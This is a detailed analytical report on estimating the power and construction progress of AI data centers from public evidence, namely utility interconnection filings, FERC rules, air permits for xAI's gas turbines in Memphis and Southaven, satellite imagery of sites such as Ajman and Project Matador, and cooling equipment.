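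Grid operators can discourage speculative connection requests by charging for a place in the queue. The Southwest Power Pool (SPP), which runs the grid in part of the central United States, requires a $10,000 application fee and a $100,000 study deposit for large loads, plus another $200,000 if a more detailed electrical study is needed. FERC accepted these rules in January 2026 and found that the deposits would discourage speculative requests.

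These payments probably discourage the least serious applicants, but a well-funded developer could pay the full $310,000 in several places and still consider the money well spent. Epoch AI puts the typical cost of a data center at $30 billion per gigawatt of facility power, so even a 50 MW site would cost about $1.5 billion, and $310,000 is about 0.02% of that.

Later commitments are more informative because they cost more. According to Data Center Dynamics' *Utility firm MLGW defends support of xAI data center in Memphis, Tennessee*, xAI pledged $24 million for its first new substation in Memphis, and MLGW would repay the money through monthly rebates before taking over the substation. Meta's agreement with Entergy includes minimum monthly charges. FERC has asked PJM to consider standard agreements under which large customers would pay for the grid upgrades they cause. An analyst can therefore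 give little weight to a bare request, more to a finished study, and most to a signed contract with a substation under construction.

The megawatts in a contract are the most the site may draw. PJM's transmission companies told FERC that many data centers start with a much lower load and reach full demand only after expanding.

### The new federal rules

FERC is changing how large loads connect to the grid. On June 18, 2026, it ordered each of the six regional grid operators under its authority to show that its existing rules were adequate or propose better ones, according to the National Law Review's *FERC Takes Further Action on Co-Located Load* (2026). FERC suggested defining a "large load" as a new commercial or industrial customer at a single site with a peak load of at least 50 MW, connected at more than 69 kilovolts. It also wanted grid operators to study requests within 60 to 90 days.

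FERC's orders to grid operators leave room for regional differences because they contain guidance but no single national set of rules (Willkie, *FERC Directs Grid Operators to Reform Procedures for Large Loads*, 2026). The operators filed their proposals on November 16 for FERC to rule on. PJM wants to study large loads and new power plants together in a one-year review, while other operators focused on matters such as flexible demand and cost transparency (Howland, *Grid operators file closely watched large load interconnection reforms at FERC*, 2026).

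If FERC accepts them, outsiders should be able to learn more about procedures and costs. Tariffs, which set out grid operators' terms and prices, are public, so outsiders could read about a study process that is now only a utility's internal practice. FERC also asked PJM to be more transparent about the cost of grid upgrades for large loads. An itemized list of upgrades could be useful even without customers' names, because a new substation has a location, a date and an approximate size.

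It is less clear whether the reforms will make more names and megawatt figures public, because grid operators can collect more information without publishing it. SPP, for example, requires large loads to send it their power consumption in real time. This data would be about the best evidence of activity an outsider could get, but SPP needs it to keep the grid stable and has no general duty to publish it.

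States will also continue to decide much of what information becomes public. FERC acknowledges that states regulate retail sales to large customers and the siting of data centers. In October it rejected most of an earlier PJM plan, partly because the plan's rules for cutting power to large loads intruded on state authority (Howland, 2026, *FERC rejects most of PJM’s large load interconnection plan*). Most of what outsiders know about Hyperion's power supply comes from a state proceeding, and the new federal rules don't require other states to hold similar ones. The June orders don't cover ERCOT, because Texas has authority over wholesale power sales within that region.

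### When a site makes its own power

These records exist because a customer wants power from the grid. If a site generates its own electricity, the utility may have nothing to study, no contract to sign and no reason to ask a regulator to approve new plants. MLGW says it has no authority over what xAI generates on its own property.

An estimate based only on connected load would have put xAI's Colossus 2, one of the largest sites on Epoch AI's list, at zero. In May 2025 MLGW reported that xAI wasn't using significant electricity at its second Memphis property, on Tulane Road, and hadn't submitted a final request for power there. xAI then supplied Colossus 2 from gas turbines across the state line in Southaven, Mississippi. As of May 2026 the site had no utility power, according to Cleanview.

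According to MLGW's update, xAI had first asked for 260 MW at Tulane Road, and the two sides had since discussed as much as 1.1 GW. MLGW never studied these figures, and a strict filter wouldn't count them as a request. Yet the higher figure was a reasonable indication of xAI's plans, since Colossus 2 had 946 MW of IT power by November, or about 1.3 GW at a peak PUE of 1.4. Filtering out early requests makes the totals more accurate, but it can also remove the first sign of a real project.

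Epoch AI says that data centers that start on their own power almost always connect to the grid eventually. Private generation may therefore only delay the connection request, study and contract, perhaps until the chips have been running for some time.

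## Air permits for gas turbines and backup generators

A site that generates its own electricity usually burns gas, and in the United States burning fuel on that scale normally requires an air permit. Sites that take all their power from the grid usually need one too, for their diesel backup generators. On-site generation can remove the utility filing, but the air permit often describes the power equipment in more detail than a utility would. xAI's two sites near Memphis are a good test of how far outsiders can rely on these permits, because environmental groups, journalists and analysts kept photographing the turbines while regulators were still deciding about them.

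### What an application contains

States and counties issue most air permits, under plans that the federal Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) has approved. The NAACP's *Complaint* (2026) in its lawsuit against xAI explains the rules in Mississippi. In an area that meets federal air quality standards, a new plant that could emit at least 250 tons of a regulated pollutant a year must get a permit before construction starts and use the best available pollution controls. Smaller sources also need a permit unless one of the state's listed exemptions applies.

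The threshold applies to potential emissions, meaning what the equipment could emit if it ran as much as the permit allows. To calculate these, the regulator needs the number of units, the model and rating of each, and the hours they may run in a year. It also has to model how the pollution spreads, so the applicant submits a site plan showing where the exhaust stacks are. The owner's name is also on the application, though the owner may be an unfamiliar subsidiary. xAI's permit in Memphis went to CTC Property LLC, and its power plant in Southaven belongs to MZX Tech LLC.

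An analyst can use the permitted operating hours to help tell what the machines are for. A turbine that supplies the site needs permission to run all year, while a backup generator needs only enough hours for regular tests and the occasional power failure. Applicants for backup generators often accept a low limit on hours because it keeps their potential emissions under the permitting threshold.

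Permits can also provide dates. In Mississippi, the state must let the public read and comment on an application for a major new source, and the owner must certify that construction is complete before starting the source up.

### From a list of machines to megawatts

The simplest estimate multiplies the number of units by the nameplate capacity of each. In March 2026 Mississippi gave xAI a permit for 41 permanent gas turbines at Southaven. Cleanview's breakdown by model gives the following total.

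| Model | Units | Megawatts each | Total (MW) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solar Titan 130 | 17 | 16.5 | 280.5 |
| Solar Titan 350 | 16 | 35 | 560 |
| ProEnergy PE6000 | 8 | 50 | 400 |
| All | 41 | | 1,240.5 |

This is how much the plant could generate with every turbine at its full rating. The data center's facility power could be quite different for several reasons.

Even the rating of a single machine can be uncertain. Cleanview rates the Solar SMT-130, a trailer-mounted turbine that xAI has used at both sites, at 16.5 MW, while the NAACP's complaint lists it at 13 MW. In September 2025 xAI's consultant told the Mississippi regulator that 18 turbines at Southaven would have a combined output of 400.5 MW. That total exactly matches ratings of 16.5 MW for each of the seven SMT-130s, 25 MW for each of the ten TM2500s and 35 MW for the single M35. Using the complaint's ratings, the total would be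 less than 365 MW. Some of the difference may arise because makers quote ratings for standard conditions and turbines produce less in hot weather. An analyst should at least use one set of ratings throughout.

Owners also install spare units because turbines need maintenance and a site without a grid connection has no other backup. At GW Ranch in West Texas, for example, the nameplate capacity is about 50% higher than the delivered output described in the permit.

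Backup generators are harder to interpret because their total capacity can be more or less than the site's load. Suppose a permit covers 300 MW of diesel generators, made up of 100 units of 3 MW each. If one in five is a spare and the rest can power the whole site, facility power is 240 MW. But the operator may have chosen to back up only part of the load, because a training run can stop during a power failure and resume from a saved copy. If those 240 MW cover only half the load, facility power is 480 MW. At a peak PUE of 1.3, IT power is about 185 MW in the first case and 370 MW in the second, and the permit may not show which is right.

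An analyst who looked only at air permits would also miss batteries, which emit nothing and don't need one. Cleanview counted 119 Tesla Megapacks at Colossus 1 and estimates that together they can deliver roughly 120 MW.

Finally, a permit describes a plan, and plans change. xAI's turbines show how large the difference between the permit and the site can become.

### Colossus 1: 35 turbines and a permit for 15

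By June 12, 2024, xAI had at least 16 gas turbines at Colossus 1, with a combined capacity of 105 MW, according to a letter to Musk from House Energy and Commerce Committee Democrats (2026). That summer the Shelby County Health Department, which issues air permits in Memphis, said the turbines were exempt but did not make clear which exemption applied. On January 3, 2025, xAI applied for a permit for 15 turbines.

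In spring 2025 the Southern Environmental Law Center (SELC), a nonprofit law firm, published aerial photographs that showed 35 turbines. Data Center Dynamics reported in April that SELC put their combined capacity at 422 MW. The number of turbines had roughly doubled since June 2024, but their capacity had quadrupled because the average per turbine had risen from less than 7 MW to about 12 MW. Counting the turbines without identifying their models would have suggested that capacity had only doubled.

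A thermal image from July 1 still showed 24 turbines on the site. The next day the county issued the permit for 15 turbines. xAI later removed more of the temporary units, and Cleanview counted 12 turbines in a satellite image from May 2026.

The 15 turbines in the application, at 16.5 MW each, total 247.5 MW, around 40% less than the capacity of the turbines SELC had photographed. Adding the 150 MW of grid power that xAI had by May 2025 gives about 398 MW, well below the roughly 476 MW that Epoch AI's chip estimate implies at full load. With all 35 photographed turbines and the grid power, the site would have had 572 MW. The photographs are therefore more consistent with the estimated number of chips than the application is, but the comparison is rough because xAI was still adding chips and removing turbines.

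Several accounts get the order of events wrong. Data Center Dynamics reported in April 2025 that xAI had more than twice as many turbines as the 15 "it has been permitted to operate", but the permit came almost three months later. Cleanview also describes the site as "originally permitted" for 15. Wittenberg (2026), in *xAI gets air permit for unauthorized gas turbines*, reports that more than 30 turbines ran there for over a year before the permit, which is hard to reconcile with a count of 16 in June 2024 and SELC's count of 18 that August. The House Democrats' letter says the number rose to 35 between June 2025 and March 2026, but one of the articles it cites for this appeared in April 2025, so the years are probably a mistake.

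These errors change what the case shows about how reliable permits are. In April 2025 xAI had no permit for the turbines, and the only official figure was in an application that covered fewer than half of the machines on the site. If xAI had held a permit for 15 turbines, the case would instead show an owner exceeding its permit.

### Southaven: no permit for the first turbines

xAI powers Colossus 2 from the site of a former power plant in Southaven, which MZX Tech bought in July 2025. That month xAI told the Mississippi Department of Environmental Quality (MDEQ) that it planned to use gas turbines there. MDEQ replied on July 29 that portable turbines on trailers would not need a permit. Without an application, the public had no list of machines to read.

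xAI's consultant did keep MDEQ informed by email, and these emails later became evidence in court. On August 18 the plan was for 16 turbines. By September 6 it was 17, and four days later the consultant reported that one more was coming. Yet a list that the consultant sent in November gave August 29 as the date by which all 18 had arrived. Either the list or the earlier emails must be wrong, so even a regulator in direct contact with the company didn't have a reliable count. In December the consultant announced another nine, for a total of 27.

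Outsiders could check these numbers from the air because the turbines are large. The law firm Greenberg Traurig cites the plaintiffs' description of machines 100 feet (30 meters) long and weighing more than 200,000 pounds. Aerial photographs from October 31, 2025, confirmed that there were 18, and thermal images from the same day showed heat from at least nine running turbines. In late January 2026, journalists from the nonprofit newsroom Floodlight flew a thermal camera over the site on a drone. Floodlight's *'A different set of rules'* reports that 15 of the 27 turbines were running, and that public records showed xAI had used 18 of them since at least November.

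The images and the records are consistent, because a thermal image shows which turbines are hot at one moment, while the records cover everything that ran over a longer period. Some turbines may have been spares, and the consultant had told MDEQ that the nine newest would not run until they had pollution controls. The complaint's figure of 495 MW is the combined rating of all 27 turbines, which is more than the site was using on the day of the flight.

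Mississippi issued the permit for the 41 permanent turbines on March 10, 2026. These are separate from the temporary turbines, and Cleanview found that none of the permanent ones was in place by mid-May. An analyst who relied on the permit in March would have put the site's capacity at 1.24 GW, about two and a half times what was there. Adding the temporary turbines to that figure would also have been a mistake, because xAI intends the permanent plant to replace the temporary one.

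The NAACP sued xAI on April 14, citing an April 7 satellite image that showed at least 27 turbines. The number rose so quickly that most public figures were soon out of date. *Pollution from Musk’s unpermitted xAI power project hits hardest in Black communities* reports, from records Reuters obtained through a public records request, 57 temporary turbines at Southaven and two more at a location Reuters couldn't determine, about double the 27 the company had acknowledged. At the end of July, SpaceX put the number at 69.

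| Date | Temporary turbines at Southaven | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| October 31, 2025 | 18, at least 9 running | Aerial and thermal photographs |
| Late January 2026 | 27, of which 15 running | Floodlight's drone footage |
| April 7, 2026 | At least 27 | Satellite image |
| May 9, 2026 | 57 | Court papers |
| Mid-May 2026 | 59 | Cleanview's count from satellite images |
| June 2026 | 60, with 1,445 MW | Court papers |
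| July 2026 | 69 | SpaceX's statement |

Cleanview's count of 59 turbines is close to the 57 that court papers list for a few days earlier, so counting turbines in overhead images seems to work well when the image is recent. According to Cleanview, environmental groups believed there were 33 before MDEQ confirmed 46. Cleanview dates the 33 to the filing of the lawsuit, but the complaint lists 27, so the 33 probably comes from the following weeks. A count can be badly out of date within a month when a company adds 30 turbines in under seven weeks.

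Capacity also grew faster than the number of turbines, as it had in Memphis. The first 27 averaged about 18 MW, and the 60 in June averaged 24 MW. If the nine that followed also averaged 24 MW, the 69 turbines had a total capacity of about 1.66 GW. Epoch AI's November estimate for Colossus 2 implies that the site needs about 1.3 GW at full load, which would leave about a fifth of the turbines as spares. That share is plausible for a plant with no grid connection. However, xAI was due to start removing temporary turbines in August, so the capacity and load figures may not refer to the same equipment.

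Much of this information became public only because of the lawsuit. xAI told the court that its data centers "cannot currently function" without the turbines, which confirmed that the data centers had no other adequate power supply. The 1,445 MW figure comes from a declaration the company filed in June. In July the House Democrats asked Musk for each turbine's model, dates and places of use, and permit status. An ordinary permit application would have included much of this information before the first turbine arrived.

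The same site shows that construction can start without a permit. La Nación's *SpaceXAI started Southaven data center construction without water permits, Mississippi alleges* reports that work on two properties began without the permits that protect streams from construction runoff. MDEQ learned this at a meeting with the company in July 2026. Its inspectors thought that construction at one of the properties, the planned MACROHARDRR data center, had started around the beginning of the year. Anyone relying on the permit to detect construction would have been at least six months late, whereas cleared ground is visible from above within days.

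Emissions can also be estimated by satellite. Myers reports in *Study* that researchers used a NASA air-quality satellite to estimate nitrogen oxide emissions from the Southaven turbines. Since February 2026, those estimates have averaged about 19 times the level the state permit anticipates. The permit covers the permanent turbines, so the comparison doesn't show that xAI violated it, but it does show how poorly the permit described what was running.

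### Does a turbine on a trailer need a permit?

The legal dispute is mainly about whether a turbine on a trailer is a stationary source of pollution, which needs a permit, or a mobile source, which doesn't. The answer also determines how much outsiders can learn, since operators don't file permit applications for exempt turbines.

The NAACP, represented by SELC and the environmental law organization Earthjustice, argues that mobile sources are things such as cars, trains and construction equipment, which pollute while they move. Under the federal standard for gas turbines, a turbine is stationary if it does not propel itself while working, even if it is "mounted on a vehicle for portability." None of the fifteen categories of exemption in Mississippi's rules is for temporary use. The NAACP estimates that the first 27 turbines could emit about 1,700 tons of nitrogen oxides a year, nearly seven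 times the federal threshold. It wants the court to stop the turbines until xAI has permits, and to impose fines.

The EPA took the same view in a January 15, 2026 rule. It wrote that it had always treated combustion turbines, even portable ones, as stationary sources, and warned that an exemption could leave them "subject to no emission standards at all."

xAI's position is that its turbines are mobile because they stand on trailers, and temporary because each will stay for less than a year. It also argued that the NAACP had no standing to sue and that the Clean Air Act's provision for lawsuits by citizens is unconstitutional. On the pollution itself, the company said in July that local air quality "continues to meet or exceed EPA standards", according to Engadget's *SpaceXAI says it will take a year to fully remove unpermitted gas*.

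Local regulators have sided with xAI. MDEQ told Floodlight that the EPA's rule leaves such decisions to the states and changed nothing under Mississippi law. In Memphis, environmental groups appealed the county's permit in July 2025, arguing that the health department had wrongly treated the turbines as "nonroad engines", a category meant for portable machinery. xAI called the appeal "baseless", according to Black Enterprise's *NAACP Challenges Elon Musk’s xAI Facility In Memphis Over Health Risks*. Hardiman's *State of Mississippi defends Elon Musk’s Southaven turbines* reports that Mississippi has also told the federal court that the NAACP's lawsuit threatens the state's ability to regulate its own environment.

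The US Justice Department asked to join the case in June 2026 to have it dismissed. It argued that the federal government may end a citizen's lawsuit under the Clean Air Act because enforcing the act is the EPA's job. It also argued that shutting off the turbines would threaten national security, since the military uses a version of xAI's Grok model. The EPA's administrator joined the motion in July, E&E News' *EPA joins DOJ’s legal defense of Musk’s xAI* reports. This is in tension with the agency's January rule, though the motion mainly concerned who may bring such a case. The Justice Department said that whether the turbines needed a permit was Mississippi's decision and that the state had "decided no permit was required", according to IBTimes UK's *Trump Administration Tried to Shut Down Pollution Lawsuit Against Elon Musk's AI*.

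The judge, Debra Brown, has so far rejected the main arguments against the lawsuit. On October 19 she let the Justice Department join the case but refused to dismiss it. The Vanguard USA's *Judge keeps NAACP suit over xAI Colossus 2 turbines alive* reports that on October 30 she also refused xAI's request for dismissal. She found that the turbines are not mobile sources, citing their size and that they don't move under their own power while operating.

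The EPA's rule and the court both support the environmental groups' reading of the definition, which seems the stronger one. But Brown had not yet ruled on the NAACP's request to stop the turbines while the case continues, and MDEQ says it isn't bound by her order because it isn't a party to the case. On November 30 the federal government asked for permission to appeal, according to Setty (2026), in *Feds Seek Appeal On Bid To End NAACP's XAI Pollution Suit*.

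SELC challenged the permit for the 41 permanent turbines in April, and the state's permit board upheld it after a hearing on November 9 and 10, according to Ireland's *Mississippi Permit Board Affirms Past Ruling Allowing SpaceX’s Turbines in Southaven* (2026). xAI has agreed with MDEQ to remove the temporary turbines between August 2026 and July 2027. The permanent ones are late, so MDEQ has let some temporary units run for five months beyond the usual twelve, according to Mississippi Today's *Judge denies Trump administration request to dismiss NAACP lawsuit against xAI* (2026).

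### More sites with their own power plants

Other developers are now building their own power plants. Cleanview's *Data Center Developers Want to Build Their Own Power Plants* counted four data centers with behind-the-meter power that companies had completed in the previous 18 months. Their combined capacity was 2 GW, of which xAI's two sites account for 1.5 GW. Another of the four, Vantage Data Centers' site in Virginia, has run entirely on eight gas turbines since September 2025 because the local utility couldn't connect it for years.

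Cleanview used satellite images to identify six more projects that were nearly complete, and expected them to bring the total to 3 GW by the end of 2026. The total will reach 13 GW in 2027 if every project with a signed tenant keeps to its schedule, but it could be as low as 5 GW if many are late. Both figures are far below the 90 GW that developers have announced.

Permit problems help outsiders predict delays that a contract alone would not reveal. Microsoft has a $17.4 billion contract for computing capacity from Nebius, a cloud company that is building a data center in New Jersey. Nebius is to deliver the capacity in nine stages. Seven of them depend on a 400 MW gas plant that was due to start in 2026, but Nebius has had trouble getting an air permit for it. New Mexico blocked a gas pipeline for one of OpenAI's Stargate sites, where a 2.45 GW plant is planned, and Cleanview expects that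 site to miss its 2027 target.

An approved permit is weaker evidence, because a developer can get one long before it has the money or a customer. The most useful combination is a permit that lists the machine models and a recent image that shows how many machines have arrived, because an analyst can then estimate the capacity already on the site.

At first, the public had only the images of Southaven, and other companies could copy xAI's approach. SpaceX itself agreed in April 2026 to buy about $2 billion of mobile turbines and related equipment, according to Cleanview. If higher courts accept Brown's reading of the law, companies will have to apply for permits before installing such turbines, and outsiders will be able to read the applications. If the exemption survives, a data center could run for a year, or for 17 months with an extension like the one in Mississippi, without a utility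 filing or an air permit for its main power supply.

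## Equipment and construction progress in satellite images

Building a large data center changes the land in ways that satellites can photograph, even if the owner delays applying for a permit. Satellite images can therefore show construction at sites that have no public documents. Where documents exist, the images show whether the owner is carrying out the plan. How much an analyst can learn from an image depends mainly on its resolution.

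### What each kind of image can settle

Optical satellites record reflected sunlight, so their images look like photographs taken from above. An image's resolution is the width of ground that one pixel covers. A pixel in a 10-meter image covers 100 square meters, about the area of a small house. The same area fills 400 pixels in a 50-centimeter image and about 1,100 in a 30-centimeter image.

A generator in a 12-meter container can't be made out in a satellite image with 10-meter pixels, but with 50-centimeter pixels it appears as a rectangle 24 pixels long. Fans are harder to see. At 50 centimeters per pixel, a 5-meter fan on a cooling tower is ten pixels wide, and a 90-centimeter fan on a chiller is less than two. The chiller fan is three pixels wide at 30 centimeters per pixel.

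| Image | Price | How often | What it can settle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentinel-2, 10 m | Free | About every three days, if the sky is clear | Cleared land, new buildings, finished roofs |
| Google Earth, resolution varies | Free | Irregular, often months old | Framing and much of the equipment, on whatever dates exist |
| Commercial, 50 cm | About $15 to several hundred dollars per square kilometer | From an archive or on order | Cooling towers, generators, turbines, substations |
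| Commercial, 30 cm or finer | Depends on provider and resolution | From an archive or on order | Number of fans on each cooling unit |

Commercial images cost more than their price per square kilometer suggests. A recent high-resolution image costs from hundreds to several thousand dollars, according to the Federation of American Scientists. At $1,000 each, monthly images of all 96 sites that Epoch AI covers would cost about $1.15 million a year. Free images are good enough to spot changes at a site, so an analyst can buy commercial images only when there is new equipment to identify. Older images are also easier to get than new ones, so the public can reconstruct a site's history more easily than it can see what is there today.

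Clouds also lengthen the time between usable images. If they hide a site on two passes out of three, a satellite that returns every three days gets a clear view only every nine days on average. That gap hardly matters for tracking a building that takes more than a year to finish, but it does matter for tracking turbines, since a company can bring in dozens within weeks.

### Telling a data center from a warehouse

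The main hall of a large data center looks like a warehouse from above because both are big buildings with flat, pale roofs. Epoch AI tells them apart by the equipment outside. A building with only trucks and loading bays around its edges is probably a warehouse. A factory might have cooling units, backup generators or a substation, but rarely all three on the scale that an AI data center needs.

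Cooling towers are rectangular blocks with a row of large round openings on top. Air-cooled chillers are smaller boxes with many small fans in a grid. Backup generators are pale boxes in rows, usually along the walls of the hall, but they have no fans. Gas turbines that supply the site's main power are larger, and their exhaust stacks look like circles from above. A switchyard, which routes power without changing its voltage, is a gray lot of steel frames much like a substation, but it generally has no transformers.

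Amazon's standard building is the most important exception. It can hold tens of thousands of Trainium chips, Amazon's own AI accelerators, but it has no obvious fans outside that Epoch AI could use to estimate the site's power. This is a serious gap for now, because Amazon owns some of the largest AI data centers, but Epoch AI expects the design to become less practical as chips draw more power in the same space. An analyst can still recognize such a site by other equipment, such as the rows of backup generators that the Federation's study identifies at Amazon's site in Madison County, Mississippi.

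Other equipment isn't visible because it is indoors. This is usually true of water-cooled chillers and often true of substations in China, though the cables coming out of a building can still show that it contains a substation.

Equipment visible in an image can also belong to someone else. At a data center site in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates, a utility's power station stood next to the plot before construction began. Someone who saw only the finished site might count the station as part of the data center. Earlier images show that the station was there first, but they don't show whom it serves, because a data center can draw power from an older substation, as Colossus 1 does.

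Even experienced analysts can misidentify cooling equipment. At Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin, Epoch AI mistook air-cooled condensers for cooling towers and calculated 1.5 GW, which was unrealistic for a building of that size. The error would have been much harder to notice if the result had been plausible.

### Reading the stages of construction

The Federation's study divides construction into eight stages: clearing the site, laying out the halls, foundations, steel framing, roofing, cladding, installing the cooling and electrical equipment, and commissioning, when engineers test the systems and put them into service. Clearing and roofing are visible in free images with 10-meter resolution, but the stages between them usually require sharper images.

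Satellite images can show the inside of a data center only during the middle stages of construction, before the roof goes on. The foundations may then show where the rows of racks will stand, and so roughly how many there will be. Once the roof is closed, an analyst needs an archived image from those few months to see the layout.

Epoch AI assumes that a building first operates 150 days after its roof is finished, because workers still have to fit out the interior, install the racks and connect the network. If the cooling or power equipment isn't in place by then, Epoch AI waits for evidence of both before counting the building as operational. The 150 days are a default, so the estimate for any one building could easily be wrong by some weeks or months.

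Cooling equipment can help show how close a data center is to completion. In September 2025 an executive at DataOne, which is building the Nebius data center in New Jersey, said delivery was imminent. *Stop Saying Half of 2026 US Datacenter Capacity Is Canceled* (Knuhtsen, Barkin and Eliahou Ontiveros, 2026) reports that images from that month showed only enough chillers for 25 MW being installed on the roof of the first building, which has a capacity of 50 MW. Workers were still installing the rest on December 15. The company's original target had been 100 MW by the end of the year.

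A hall can't run at full load without enough cooling, so missing chillers show that it isn't at full load. Installed chillers are weaker evidence, because a fully equipped hall may still be idle. SynMax's *From Land Clearing to Thermal Signatures* describes a drone survey of the same campus that found a 50 MW building with cooling units across the whole roof, all of them cold.

### Ajman: an announcement checked against eight images

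The Federation's 2026 study used eight free images from Google Earth and Sentinel-2 to compare what Khazna announced for its Ajman site with what was there. Khazna, the largest builder of data centers in the Middle East and North Africa, is still building the site. It planned 20 halls of 5 MW each, or 100 MW in total.

| Date | What Khazna announced | What the images showed |
|---|---|---|
| May 3, 2024 | Nothing yet | Two fenced construction yards |
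| October 14, 2024 | | Outline of the site, with a dark line of disturbed ground |
| October 15, 2024 | Ground broken; operational by the third quarter of 2025 | |
| November 16, 2024 | | The dark line was the start of a paved road |
| April 3, 2025 | | Foundations unfinished, with bare ground to the east |
| April 21, 2025 | "Steel structures" complete | |
| May 28 and June 10, 2025 | | Pale material, probably concrete slabs, over a dark foundation layer |
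| August 22, 2025 | | Metal framing well advanced, but foundation still exposed at the eastern end |
| November 13, 2025 | | Significant progress on the roof |

The image from the day before confirms Khazna's claim to have broken ground. The claim about steel was inaccurate, according to the study, but the study relies mainly on the April 3 image, which was taken 18 days before the press release, and builders can do a lot in that time. The later images are stronger evidence. If Khazna meant the metal framing visible in August, that framing was only nearing completion four months after the company had called it complete.

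The study acknowledges that Khazna may not use "steel structures" to mean the metal framing in the images. If Khazna meant, for example, that a factory had finished making the steel parts, satellite images could not disprove the claim. This weakens the study's suggestion that the company timed the press release to look further ahead than it was.

Khazna had promised a working data center by the end of September 2025, but work on the roof was still under way in mid-November. Epoch AI estimates 150 days from a finished roof to first operation, so even if the roof had been finished on the day of the last image, the data center would first operate in April 2026. Khazna had already changed its forecast in April 2025, when it said the initial phase would be complete in December 2026, 26 months after it broke ground. The study gives 18 to 30 months as the usual time from concept to commissioning,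 so the new date was realistic, unlike the original one.

### Project Matador: a site where nothing moved

Fermi America's Project Matador in Texas was an easier case because the images showed almost no activity. The company raised $746 million in a public share sale in October 2025. CoStar's *Boardroom dustup casts shadow over plans for West Texas mega data center* reports that the company planned an 11 GW campus, with the first 1.1 GW complete by the end of 2026.

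In April 2026, Fermi claimed to have completed the first stage of construction. To check this, Cleanview also compared images from one month to the next and found no progress. Cleanview's *The World's Largest Planned Data Center Is Running Into Trouble* (2026) concluded that the project was at least a year behind the schedule in the company's share offering. "First stage of construction" is as vague as "steel structures", and Fermi may have meant only groundwork, but images that show no change are hard to reconcile with a campus that was supposed to deliver 1.1 GW within nine months.

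The images couldn't show why work had stopped, but Cleanview attributes the standstill to the lack of a tenant. Fermi's first major tenant had pulled out in December 2025, taking with it $150 million in expected construction funding. Axios' *Trump-branded AI data center megaproject stalls, CEO departs* (2026) reports that Fermi had told regulators in its filings that it no longer expected to meet its 2026 target, which supports the finding about the schedule.

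Cleanview also estimated that if Fermi signed a main tenant that same month, its first buildings could open in May 2027, about 13 months later. In November 2026, Fermi announced that a large customer had made commitments toward an initial 600 MW but had not yet signed a long-term lease. The Financial Times identified the customer as Amazon, according to Ashraf's *FRMI Stock Clocks Best Day Ever After Report Names Amazon*. Counting 13 months from the announcement gives December 2027. Fermi is aiming for first power around mid-2027, which could still fit that timeline because a site can have power before its buildings are ready. Fermi planned to start mobilizing at the site by December 1, and new images can show whether it did.

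### Are 40% of projects late?

Ajman and Matador are single cases, and analysts may have picked them because something looked wrong. SynMax, which sells satellite analysis to energy and shipping firms, has looked at the whole US market. According to PYMNTS's *Permitting Hurdles and Labor Shortages Threaten AI Data Center Timelines*, the Financial Times used SynMax's data to report on April 16, 2026, that almost 40% of US data center projects due in 2026 were likely to be more than three months late.

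SynMax notes when land clearing starts and when the first structure goes up, then uses the construction times of earlier projects to estimate the earliest, median and latest completion dates for the new one. SynMax's *You Knew Before the Financial Times Did* describes a data center due on June 30, 2026, where clearing had begun only in March and there was still no structure in late April. SynMax's median estimate was December 2027. The method can also find projects that are ahead of schedule, such as a building due at the end of 2027 that had a median estimate of May 2027.

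SynMax says it does not conduct interviews or review permits. Yet Tom's Hardware's *Analytics group signals possible delays at 40% of AI data center construction* describes the images as cross-checked against permits, public statements and interviews. Both descriptions can be right if the Financial Times did the checking, but neither source makes this clear.

One of the projects is a campus in Shackelford County, Texas, that Oracle is to equip for OpenAI. It will have ten buildings and 1.4 GW of capacity, and the companies planned to deliver it in the second half of 2026. In early April, images showed that builders had cleared land for six buildings and only one was taking shape. SynMax thought one building might be ready by the end of the year but considered 2027 more realistic. OpenAI and Oracle replied that construction was on schedule.

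The companies may have been using a different schedule. SynMax notes that companies announce opening dates years ahead and then quietly move them, so a project can be late by its original date and on time by its current one. The companies' statements quoted by Tom's Hardware contain no dates. The images are more informative, since finishing ten buildings by December would have required extraordinary speed.

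SynMax's *How Accurate Is Our Data Center Forecasting?* tests the company's forecasts on 168 projects, totaling 11 GW, that another data provider expected in September 2025 to open by the end of June 2026. Only 5.5 GW opened on time. Twelve projects had official dates earlier than SynMax thought possible, and 11 of them were late. Another 39 had official dates between SynMax's earliest and median estimates, and 31 of them were late.

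This is decent evidence that a very early official date is a warning sign. But about half the capacity on the list was late, so predicting a delay for every project would also have been right for about half the capacity. SynMax ran the test itself and sells the forecasts. Its group sizes also seem inconsistent, because it counts 100 projects with dates before the median estimate, but the groups of 12 and 39 total only 51.

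The other objection is about which projects belong on such a list. Knuhtsen and colleagues at the research firm SemiAnalysis criticize a separate, widely repeated claim that companies will delay or cancel half of the US capacity due in 2026. They argue that the data behind it mostly covers large public announcements, many from inexperienced developers who never had a realistic schedule. Their own forecast of what the largest cloud companies will build for themselves in North America by the end of 2026 had changed by only about 1% in six months. SemiAnalysis sells its forecasts, and outsiders can't check most of its data.

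The two firms' findings are compatible. SynMax compares construction with the dates that companies announce, while SemiAnalysis discounts unrealistic dates from the start, so a missed deadline need not change its forecast. If delays are concentrated among new developers, the 40% figure probably overstates how often a company like Google or Meta is late with its own sites. A white paper from the Oxford Smith School and the brokerage Marex estimates that up to 50% of planned AI data centers are behind schedule, but that figure also depends on which projects are counted.

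A forecast that uses only images can also miss delays that start away from the site. At Project Jupiter, the Stargate campus whose gas pipeline New Mexico blocked, Cleanview saw land clearing in October 2025 but no building going up by April 2026. An analyst could tell from this that construction was slow, but Knuhtsen and colleagues used regulatory filings to forecast that the pipeline would delay the first power until 2029.

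## Estimating power from cooling equipment

Once the cooling equipment is in place, a satellite image can also show roughly how much power a building can use. Servers do no mechanical work and store almost no energy, so nearly all the electricity they draw immediately becomes heat. If the cooling system removed less heat than the servers produced, the hall would get hotter until the chips slowed down or switched off. At a steady temperature, heat must leave the building as fast as electrical energy enters it.

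Owners install enough cooling for full load on the hottest day they expect, so the equipment's capacity is a guide to peak power, not to current use.

### Four ways to get rid of heat

Some kinds of cooling equipment remove far more heat per fan than others, so the analyst has to identify the type before counting anything.

| Equipment | How it gives off heat | What an image shows |
|---|---|---|
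| Air-cooled chiller | A compressor moves heat from the water into a refrigerant, and fans blow air over the refrigerant's coils | Boxes with many small fans |
| Cooling tower | Fans draw air through falling water, and some of the water evaporates | Blocks with a few large fans |
| Dry cooler | Fans blow air over closed, finned pipes full of water | Banks of fans, which may be large |
| Air-cooled condenser | The same, but the pipes contain refrigerant vapor, which turns back into liquid | Much the same as a dry cooler |

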